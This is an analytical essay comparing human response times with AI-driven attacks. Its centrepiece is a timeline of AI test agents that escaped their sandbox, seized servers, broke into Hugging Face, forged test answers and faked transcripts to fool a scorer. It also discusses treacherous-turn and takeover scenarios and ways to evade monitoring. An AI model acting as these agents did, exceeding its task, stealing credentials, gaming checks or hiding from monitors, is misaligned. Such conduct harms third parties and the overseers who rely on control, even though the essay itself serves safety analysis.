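Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The inequality from missile defence gives an idea of which automatic response would have been worthwhile. If staff never respond in time, one alarm in a thousand is genuine, and a genuine attack costs $250 million, a machine should act on its own only if responding to a false alarm costs less than about $250,000. Cutting off the Odessa office for an hour would surely cost less than that, though shutting down the whole of Maersk for that long would surely cost more. Cutting off Odessa within the first few seconds might have saved the rest of the company.

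### Weapons, disease and persuasion

An AI might also direct drones or missiles, either because it had broken into a military network or because an army had put it in charge. These would fly no faster than if a person had launched them. A cruise missile as fast as the one USS Gravely shot down covers 100 km in about five and a half minutes. A small drone flying at 100 km/h reaches a target 5 km away in three minutes, while a long-range propeller drone at 180 km/h needs almost three hours to cover 500 km. An AI could launch many at once, which would leave less time to respond to each. Ships already have weapons such as the Phalanx for the final seconds before impact, and these work the same way whoever launched the missile.

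For an engineered disease, execution starts when the first person catches it, and at first nobody notices. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* (Pekar et al., 2021) estimates that the first case of COVID-19 occurred between mid-October and mid-November 2019. Wuhan's health authorities announced the outbreak on 31 December, between six and a half and eleven weeks later. In the West African Ebola epidemic, the first known patient fell ill in December 2013, and laboratories identified the virus in March 2014. Neither outbreak was an attack. A deliberate release could start with many cases, which might give defenders less time before the outbreak was large.

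Even the ambitious target that Frieden and colleagues proposed in 2021 gives countries 15 days: seven to detect an outbreak, one to report it and seven to complete the first response steps. People can also step in while the attacker is still preparing. Many firms that sell synthetic DNA, for instance, check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, and their staff can hold a doubtful order for days without much harm.

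Persuasion and political influence are slower still. Russia's Internet Research Agency began its operation against the United States about two years before the 2016 presidential election. Other methods are quicker. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, someone released a fake recording of a party leader apparently discussing how to rig the vote. False news can also move share prices within minutes, which is one reason exchanges have automatic trading halts. But gaining lasting political power through persuasion requires changing many minds, or a few important ones, and then waiting for votes, appointments or laws.

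People can sometimes reverse an election result after the vote. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election on 6 December 2024, 12 days after the vote, following intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. Romanians voted again the next May. How much the campaign had changed the result remained in dispute, so a judge needs time to decide such a case, which is very different from deciding whether to shoot at a missile.

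### Which attacks resemble an incoming missile?

The table below compares these attacks. The times for weapons are calculated from typical speeds, and the preparation times for weapons and disease are the least certain entries.

| Type of attack | Preparation | Execution | Last moment a person could stop it | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid (Ukraine, 2015) | 6 to 19 months | About 30 minutes | Before the breakers open; for the third company, up to half an hour later | Power back in six hours, remote control still out after two months |
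| Data theft from a network | Hours to days with AI agents, weeks or more without | Minutes to hours | Before the first important file leaves | Victims can close the access but can't recall the data |
| Destructive malware (NotPetya) | Weeks to months | 16 to 45 seconds in parts or all of one network | Before the malware enters the network | Partly, if backups survive |
| Drones and missiles | Unknown, probably weeks or more | Minutes to hours of flight, with seconds at the end | Before launch, or early in a long flight | No |
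| Engineered disease | Unknown, and slowed by laboratory work | Weeks to months before anyone notices | Before release; afterwards people can only limit the spread | Deaths are permanent |
| Persuasion and political influence | Weeks to years | Usually weeks or more | When the vote or decision takes effect, sometimes later | Often, at a cost |

Point defence was made to stop missiles in their last few seconds of flight, so the missile row fits. An AI's involvement makes more difference before launch, when people can keep control by requiring a person to authorise each launch.

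Destructive malware is the closest match on a computer network. Once it is inside, people have no time to respond, much of the damage is permanent without backups, and isolating one office by mistake is tolerable. An attack is harder to recognise than at sea, because NotPetya arrived with trusted software and used real passwords. But few legitimate programs log in to hundreds of computers within seconds and then restart them, so an automated defence could detect the malware spreading even if it missed it arriving.

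Data theft, like a missile strike, is fast and can't be undone. But it is easier to mistake for something else, because an agent copying files with a stolen password looks much like an employee copying files. An automatic defence would therefore have to act on weak evidence, which is reasonable for suspending one account for an hour but not for shutting down a hospital's network.

The Ukrainian attack is weak support for an automatic response, even though its final half hour was fast. The companies had months in which a person could have removed the intruders, and an automatic lock might have blocked the operators who were trying to keep the power on. The argument for an automatic response would be stronger if an AI could do the intruders' months of preparation overnight. Limiting what each workstation can do would help whether the preparation took months or a night.

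A disease can do harm as permanent as a missile's, but a delay of minutes hardly matters. Li and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the early epidemic in Wuhan doubled every 7.4 days. At that rate, a government that spends a day deciding faces about 10% more cases, and one that notices the outbreak three weeks late faces about seven times as many. Faster detection is therefore worth far more than automatically closing a city, which would do enormous harm if the alarm were false.

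Political influence gives people the most time to respond. It is also the hardest attack to recognise, because an AI's campaign may consist of the same arguments, posts and donations as an honest one. An automatic system that deleted political messages or cancelled a vote on a false alarm would do much of the damage people feared from the AI.

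## How quickly did people stop the runaway agents of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, the public library of AI models. Nobody had told them to. Both companies later published timelines that often record the agents' actions to the minute, so we can compare those actions with what people knew at the time.

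People had plenty of time to stop the agents at first. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but on-call staff let the agents continue. OpenAI stopped them on 5 July, after they had crashed a server, and restarted the tests two days later. The agents got out again and spent a weekend inside Hugging Face, which cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI's tools raised no alarm until 19 July, and the company realised a day later that the intruders at Hugging Face were its own agents.

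### Two timelines

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which a model must find and use a weakness in a piece of software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. All the sandboxes could reach a shared server called Artifactory, which fetched software packages from the internet for them.

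GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of the damage. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

The table puts the two sides next to each other. All times in this section are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
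|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Used Artifactory to reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this around the same time |
| 26 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | No alert yet |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it went down | Responders found the takeover and shut the server down |
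| 7 July | Began new test runs | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8–9 July | Got back onto the internet and took over an outside server | OpenAI had no alert |
| 10–13 July | Found leaked login tokens and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's systems picked up signals, and staff cut access on the 13th |
| 16–17 July | Still had a way into OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
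| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Lost their accounts and network access | OpenAI contained the agents and learned that they had attacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | No known activity | OpenAI had shut down the model family and locked its weights, or so it thought |
| 29 July | One overlooked version was still running | OpenAI found it and shut it down |

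### The June alert

The trouble began on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a message in Artifactory asking if anyone had it. Other agents found the message and added their own, which required no hacking because OpenAI had given them all the same login. Two weeks later, some agents tricked Artifactory into fetching outside web pages for them, partly by using what they had read in these messages. An OpenAI team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access at around that time, but the agents continued for another month.

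On the evening of 26 June, agents got administrator rights on Artifactory. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, less than 28 hours later. The responders quite accurately traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

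The mistake is understandable. The agents were supposed to be hacking, so signs of hacking looked like the test working as intended. A radar operator who sees something fast heading for the ship can recognize the threat much more easily. The responders had detected the activity, knew where it came from, and had as much time to think as they wanted, so the agents' speed had nothing to do with the mistake.

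The agents kept control of the server for eight more days, and might have kept it longer if their own traffic hadn't crashed it late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 the next day, took the server offline, and had a rebuilt one running by 01:16, about five and a half hours after deciding that something was wrong.

OpenAI fixed the weakness the agents had used, removed the shared login and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or didn't see why it mattered, even though the responders had identified it in June. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents were on the internet again by another route. The repair had held for less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and for at most a day after the tests resumed.

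The decision to restart may have been the most damaging one of the episode, and it was not urgent. A hacking test can wait a week while people find out how the previous batch of agents got out.

### A weekend inside Hugging Face

The best independent account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. Roughly 1,200 of them found a new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

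Within hours, the agents had worked out how to forge the answers to the test, so they didn't attack Hugging Face to get them. They hoped that files there would show how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but many joined anyway to help their "peers".

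The break-in started early on a Saturday. Most of the times below come from OpenAI. The 22:43 entry and the time of the last action come from Hugging Face's investigation, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Time | Step | Time since first leak |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A booby-trapped dataset makes a Hugging Face server give away secrets | 0 |
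| 05:04 | An agent posts the stolen credentials on the message board | 26 minutes |
| 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face machine | 11.5 hours |
| 22:43 | A stolen credential gives administrator access to several clusters (groups of linked servers) | 18 hours |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | 44 hours |
| 14:14 | Last recovered action, after staff have cut network access | 58 hours |

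OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours. If Hugging Face is right that they first gained administrator access at 22:43, that took only about six and a half hours.

The intrusion was fast for its depth, but the pace of its individual steps was less remarkable. The incident replay in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions. They ran from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That averages one action every 22 seconds. The rate was one every 11 seconds on Saturday, the busiest day, and one every 76 seconds on the quietest full day.

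A person who types 50 commands an hour spends 72 seconds on each. Four such people working around the clock could have matched the agents' average rate, and seven could have matched Saturday's. These rates count only the actions that investigators recovered, so the true rates were probably higher. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Still, the recorded rate is closer to that of a small team working without sleep than to that of a worm that sends 30,000 packets a second.

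Several of Hugging Face's security systems detected odd activity, and an AI system combined the signals into one finding. But the finding was rated too low to wake the response team in time, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious alert will now page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

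A delay of hours mattered in this case. If a responder had started work at 05:04 on Saturday, when the stolen credentials appeared on the message board, and taken an hour to cancel them and switch off the leaking server, they would have finished ten hours before the agents ran their first command. Even someone who started at 16:07 would have had until 22:43 to disconnect the affected machines. By Monday afternoon, the agents had the source code and a large collection of passwords and keys.

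Hugging Face's staff didn't stop all of the agents. Many agents' runs ended early on Sunday, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the number of actions fell by half from Saturday to Sunday. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended then. If those runs had lasted another day, the agents might have got considerably further before anyone cut them off.

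### Two companies investigate the same attack

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected any of its data.

On 19 July at 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. It was 5:03 on a Sunday morning at the company's headquarters in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI's log shows what the agents did in the meantime:

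- At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.
- At 15:59 they got full control of one of the underlying machines.
- At 16:48 they created a new administrator account.

A response within an hour would have prevented all three. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause whatever set it off. Under that rule, staff would have stopped the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

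The same rule would probably have changed the outcome in June, when the responders understood the activity and decided to tolerate it. They could hardly have called it a false alarm. The default would have been to pause the test, and somebody would have needed a reason to continue.

In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories. They also found login credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials from the same set because the intruder had used them, which was how OpenAI found out who the intruder was.

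OpenAI therefore needed four days from the public announcement to connect the attack with its own agents. On 13 July, agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator passes and left a copy where other agents could read it. Agents running on a different internal model found that copy on 19 July and used it to make themselves administrators. If OpenAI had made the connection on the 17th, it would have had two days to replace the key before those agents used it.

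Shutting down the models took longer than cutting off the agents' access. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models and locked their weights by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on the 25th. On the 29th, ten days after the alert, it found another version from the same family still running with little traffic. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that this version was misbehaving. But OpenAI apparently didn't know where every copy of its models was running, which a developer needs to know to switch off a rogue model.

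### Where the time went

A response can be slow because people don't see the problem (detection), don't know who or what is behind it (attribution), misjudge how serious it is (judgement), or take a long time to carry out a decision (action). The delays in this case, some of which overlap, break down as follows.

| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| From the first forbidden internet access in May to the June alert | 32 days | Judgement: a team saw it, and the agents carried on |
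| From the June alert to shutting down Artifactory | 8 days | Judgement |
| From opening the July incident to running a rebuilt server | 5.5 hours | Action |
| From the agents' return to the internet to OpenAI's next alert | 11.5 days | Detection |
| From the first leak at Hugging Face to cutting access | About 2.5 days | Judgement: the alert got too low a rating |
| From Hugging Face's announcement to OpenAI's discovery that it was the source | 4 days | Attribution |
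| From the 19 July alert to stopping the tests | 5.5 hours | Attribution and action |
| From the 19 July alert to shutting down the last version of the model | 10 days | Action |

The shortest delay in the table is about five and a half hours, so nobody was late by only seconds. People lost time because they were asleep, misinformed or mistaken, and companies can do something about all three causes.

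Misjudged alerts are common in ordinary break-ins too. Palo Alto Networks' *Weaponized Intelligence* says that in 75% of breaches, the victim's logs contained signs that should have raised the alarm, but nobody acted on them in time. Palo Alto Networks sells products meant to fix this, so the figure may be too high.

OpenAI took about as long to notice its runaway agents as a typical company takes to notice an intruder. This delay is usually measured as dwell time, and Mandiant's figure for a typical company, which Air and colleagues used for comparison, is ten days. After the restart in July, OpenAI's agents were on the internet for eleven and a half days before the company's tools raised an alarm. Hugging Face was much faster, with at most two and a half days between the first leak and the end of the intrusion.

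But dwell time only measures how long it takes to notice an intrusion. By that measure, OpenAI did best in June, when its tool raised an alert within 28 hours of the agents taking over Artifactory. The alert did not stop the agents, which stayed for another eight days.

Reporting deadlines have a similar weakness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give them 72 hours. If both laws had applied to the takeover of Artifactory, and both deadlines had been counted from when OpenAI opened its security incident on 5 July, the New York report would have been due on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the first leak at Hugging Face. The California report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

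A regulator with the New York report might have asked why the tests were already running again. However, the takeover might not have met either law's definition of a critical incident. The reporting period also can't start until the developer realises it has something to report, and OpenAI's on-call staff didn't realise this in June. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, two days after the alert that finally led it to discover what had happened.

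### Did machine speed decide the outcome?

Hugging Face thinks speed mattered a great deal. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes its main lesson, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Agents can try more routes than a person, replace failed ones faster and leave far more evidence to sort through. SC Media argues from the incident that defence at human speed has failed. It points out that an agent can take thousands of actions that lead nowhere and still keep trying the remaining options, which a human attacker can't do for days.

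An analyst who spent one minute on each of the agents' 17,600 actions would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face used AI to review them in hours. It had to run an openly downloadable model on its own machines, because the commercial models it tried first had safeguards that blocked the work. The agents had also scrambled much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and a company that relied on such a search would not have revoked the rest.

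This supports giving defenders tools to investigate quickly. It supports automatic action less strongly, because defenders can disconnect a cluster before reading the logs. Hugging Face could have cut the agents off on Saturday and studied the 17,600 log entries on Monday.

The number of agents also mattered, which the 22-second average doesn't reflect. Within hours of the first leak, hundreds of agents had dropped other projects to join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage took part. A human hacking group can't grow that quickly. Blocking one agent or one stolen login would have achieved very little once other agents had copied the methods.

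Security engineers tend to find the story more ordinary. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a major failure of security operations. OpenAI put agents trained to find weaknesses into sandboxes that all shared one login and one internet-connected server. Browser makers have assumed for years that attackers will eventually escape the sandbox, so they build further barriers. At Hugging Face, much of the damage came from a single account that somebody had mistakenly given administrator rights. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues more broadly that "machine speed" describes only a very small subset of cyberattacks.

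Horatau seems to be right about June and the restart, when a more cautious decision would have stopped even a very fast attacker. Hugging Face has a better case about the Saturday. A person running the same attack might well have needed a week to get from the first leak to administrator access, and the weekend delay would then have done much less harm. The agents' speed turned that delay into a serious breach, but the defenders still had time to make a phone call.

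The shortest time people had to respond was the 26 minutes between the first leak and the post that shared the stolen credentials. Very few security teams could have cancelled the credentials that quickly on a Saturday morning, so an automatic block might have been faster than a person. But the agents didn't run a command on Hugging Face's machines for another 11 hours, and cancelling the credentials late would still have helped a lot.

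OpenAI says its new monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though an attack is easier to catch when you already know what it looked like. A page also helps only if the person who answers it makes a better decision than the one made on 27 June.

### Agents that weren't trying to survive

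*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that one unusual test of highly capable models with reduced safeguards is weak evidence of how often agents will do this. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary users get.

The account of how people responded also comes mainly from the two companies themselves. Investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, but their scope did not include how OpenAI detected and investigated the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say the report notes every removal that mattered to their conclusions. The times the two companies give don't always agree. Hugging Face reports that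 the agents had full control of the outside server at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI's first confirmed time is 11:34. Errors of a few hours could change the account of what happened on the Saturday, but they hardly affect delays of eight or eleven days.

The biggest reason for caution is that the agents were trying to pass a test. They made no known attempt to keep running after their test ended, including when many of the runs stopped on Sunday morning. They also weren't especially careful to hide from people. They did a lot of work on faking their own transcripts, and managed it in small ways in about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, but they did this to fool the automated scorer. They flooded Artifactory with so much traffic that it crashed, which is how OpenAI caught them the first time. They also avoided some kinds of damage. Adrien Carreira, an engineer at Hugging Face,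 told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation.

An AI trying to survive would have used the same opportunities differently. The agents had administrator control of a central server for almost nine days around the end of June. Such an AI could have spent that time quietly looking for its weights or for a machine outside the company to run on. On 19 July it could have tried to use the monitoring tool's credentials to stop the tool from detecting its activity. It would also have had reason to send fewer messages and scan less of the network, which might have slowed it down but would have given people less to notice. Agents that made little effort to hide their scanning set off the 27 June alert, which gave OpenAI two weeks to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

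## Could a far more capable AI leave people no time?

The agents of July 2026 were fast but clumsy, and they made little effort to hide from people. Their timings may be a poor guide to an AI that plans much better than people do, for three separate reasons. Such an AI could hide its preparations and then attack everywhere at once. It could think so fast, in so many copies, that it made hundreds of moves before anyone responded to the first. And the measured times are already getting shorter as models improve.

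### A strike without warning

The best-known version of the sudden-strike argument is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI whose goals conflict with its developers' has a good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they would retrain it or switch it off if they discovered the conflict. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer has that reason and attacks without warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI would not start a fight it might lose. People would then get no early, survivable attack to learn from.

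If this is right, good behaviour in tests is little evidence that an AI is safe, since a patient hostile AI would pass them too. Much depends on how well the hostile AI can pretend. If it gave itself away in one test in twenty, it would have a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred independent tests. But if it could always tell a test from real work, it would pass all hundred.

Even the most sudden strike needs preparation, though. In an example Yudkowsky gave in 2022, everyone on Earth drops dead within the same second. Before that, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, persuades somebody to mix the proteins, and uses the result to build microscopic machines that spread around the world. The deliveries and the spreading would take days at the very least. Such machines may not be possible, but in stories that rely on more familiar biology, the preparation also takes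 much longer than the attack. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025), an AI releases engineered pathogens in 30 major cities after months of preparation, which include tricking scientists into running tests that they think will help cure Alzheimer's disease.

The Phalanx can fire by itself because engineers knew in advance what an incoming missile looks like on radar. Nobody can write such a description for an attack that, by assumption, no human has thought of. If sensors recognised one such attack in a hundred, automatic action could prevent only about 1% of the expected harm, however fast it was. The prospect of a sudden strike is therefore a reason to look harder for preparations, but it gives little reason to automate the response.

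Hiding also slows an AI down, because it has to send less data, break into fewer machines and buy fewer computers. This gives people more time, but they don't know they have it, so they can use it only through measures that run all the time, like caps on outbound traffic and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A patient AI may not mind the delay, and a clever enough one may find a route that none of these measures covers.

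Current models seem some way from being able to do this. The agents that METR studied inside AI companies in early 2026 were poor at hiding and at judging plans. METR's newer tests also found weak judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

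The July agents' behaviour suggests that clumsy attempts come before skilful ones, which would give people some warning. But developers could waste that warning by training a model until the clumsy attempts stop. The training may remove the model's motive, or it may only make its attempts more skilful.

### Hundreds of moves before anyone answers

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an AI that outperforms the most capable people and can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions over the internet. Amodei imagines millions of copies of it working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

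The July agents averaged one action every 22 seconds. At that pace, an AI could take about 900 actions in the five and a half hours OpenAI needed to begin stopping its tests on 19 July. An AI a hundred times faster could take about 90,000, and by the time people decided what to do, the situation they were responding to would no longer exist.

Extra copies of an AI help only with work that can be split into parts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many workers could do them side by side. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, since each repair may reveal the next fault. A million copies could search a million machines for weaknesses very quickly, but they would be much less help in working out how one unfamiliar power station behaves.

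Faster thinking, for its part, shortens only the AI's own work. If a job takes A hours of that work and W hours of waiting for something else, an AI that works s times as fast finishes in

W + A ÷ s

hours. The table applies this to three jobs. The split between work and waiting is invented, except for the 2.2 hours that a terabyte takes to cross a 1 Gbit/s connection.

| Job | AI's own work | Waiting | Total now | Total at 100 times the speed |
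|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a company network | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Copying out a terabyte of weights | 10 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| A laboratory project | 10 days | 80 days | 90 days | 80 days |

Many physical processes are slow, like the laboratory project. A silicon wafer spends about three months in an advanced chip factory, and the factory takes years to build. A container ship needs around two weeks to cross the Pacific. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day. A cleverer designer may need fewer experiments, which can save a lot of time, but each remaining experiment takes as long as before. Institutions also add delays, because an AI that thinks faster doesn't make judges, regulators and bank staff work faster.

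An AI can get around some of these limits by taking what already exists. It doesn't need a drone factory if it can hijack drones, or a laboratory if it can persuade a scientist to run the tests. Theft can remove nearly all the waiting. Persuasion removes less, because the scientist still has to wait for the cells to grow. Persuasion works better against institutional delays, where one convincing call from a fake manager might replace a month of approvals.

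People might also do the slow work for the AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expects companies to run huge numbers of AIs throughout the economy because that is profitable, and thinks some may end up operating robots or military drones. If those AIs turned against people, they could skip escape, spread and much of the resource gathering, so the time those phases take would not protect people. This is the most worrying form of the speed argument. But companies and armies would take years to hand over that much control, and they could stop at any point.

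### What METR's trend means for each phase

METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour. METR's original trend pointed to month-long tasks (167 working hours) in 2030. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours, models would reach that length around September 2027.

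Forecasters keep having to raise their estimates. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought this was much too conservative, because METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

AI may now be speeding up its own development too. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't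 check much of this. The *AI 2027* forecasters were convinced enough to change their dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, an AI company would do better with AIs as its only researchers than with only the best human ones.

A longer time horizon mainly means that agents can carry out longer operations without human help. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a longer horizon lets them bring that speed to jobs that used to take a human team weeks. The horizon doesn't measure speed itself. A model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't work for 27 hours, and an attack doesn't take half as long each time the horizon doubles.

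The figures are also rough. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the plausible range ran from under two hours to over 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Real work may be much harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If OpenAI's real horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach each extrapolated level about 18 months late. But Naam finds that it has grown more slowly than that,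 so the gap is widening.

METR's tasks are mostly software work, which is a reasonable proxy for hacking but a poor one for physical tasks. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and estimated one model's horizon for making real coffee at about two minutes. It also can't measure horizons at 99% reliability, a level that matters more for a hidden campaign, where one mistake could expose everything.

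Greater skill shortens some parts of each phase much more than others:

| Phase | What greater skill shortens | What it changes little |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Getting access to the weights; copying, if better compression shrinks the file | The speed of the connection, and waits that access rules impose |
| Spread | Finding targets, and failed break-ins | Moving and loading large files, and the supply of suitable machines |
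| Resource gathering | Winning work, getting past identity checks, stealing accounts | Pay cycles, and the shortage of GPUs |
| Attack on a network | Preparation, perhaps from months to hours | The final harm, which can already take seconds |
| Attack with weapons or disease | Planning and design | Manufacturing, flight times, and the growth of an epidemic |

These reductions matter most when they make a phase shorter than the time people need to respond. Investigators would still have plenty of time if gathering resources took ten weeks instead of twenty, but even a good security team would probably be too late if breaking into a network took 20 minutes instead of ten hours. METR's trend therefore most strongly supports automatic defences inside networks, where the times are already short and little outside the AI slows it down.

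### A long contest, or a slow defeat

Some people who fear an AI takeover don't expect it to be quick. Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could win through numbers. In a rough calculation for an AI that arrives around 2036, he assumes training takes 10^30 computing operations and each copy needs 10^14 per second to run. The computing power that trained the AI could then run about 300 million copies for a year. These copies could earn money, recruit human allies and rent property for their servers until they were strong enough to win an open conflict.

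People would have months or years to notice such a build-up. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, where people can start fighting suddenly once they see a chance of success. But a takeover would be bad for almost everybody, so people would have more reason to unite than the two sides in a civil war. Even so, people have often failed to cooperate against shared dangers.

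Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, has examined what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that if people have AIs reliably on their side, those AIs can copy whatever strategy hostile AIs use. Each side's influence should then stay roughly in proportion to what it started with. On this view, a rogue AI with 1% of the world's computing power doesn't win by moving first, because AIs running on the other 99% can use the same strategy. But the friendly AIs have to be as capable as the rogue one and free to act as quickly. If they had to wait for a person to approve each step, they would be at a disadvantage.

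A pessimist can accept that the contest would be long and still expect people to lose it. One participant in a Washington scenario exercise based on *AI 2027* described how the players lost. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that they got every warning they could have hoped for, and they had AI servers unplugged around the world. But locking everything down properly took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off the AIs that might have been able to compete with it, and they largely agreed that it would eventually outmanoeuvre everyone.

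A game like this can't establish what would happen, because its outcome depends on what the players believe. It does show that reacting to the final attack within seconds might not help. In the exercise, a faster shutdown could have saved people only if it had come before the last copy escaped. Whether a few hidden copies are enough to win depends largely on hardware. A model that needs dozens of GPUs can't hide on a few ordinary computers, and it can't earn money or plan while dormant. To grow, it has to start using computing power again, which gives people another chance to find it. The pessimists would have a much stronger case if a model small enough for one ordinary computer could plan as well as the whole human opposition.

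### Amodei's warning about the internet

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* considered what might have happened in July if the agents had been more capable but no better behaved. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked machines. It might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

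Those six to twelve months are the time until such a swarm might exist. Amodei gave no figure for how long a takeover would last, so we can't infer from his warning whether people would have minutes or weeks to respond. He wants to slow down AI development so that safety work can keep up, starting with outside evaluators inside each company, and he didn't propose a faster defence.

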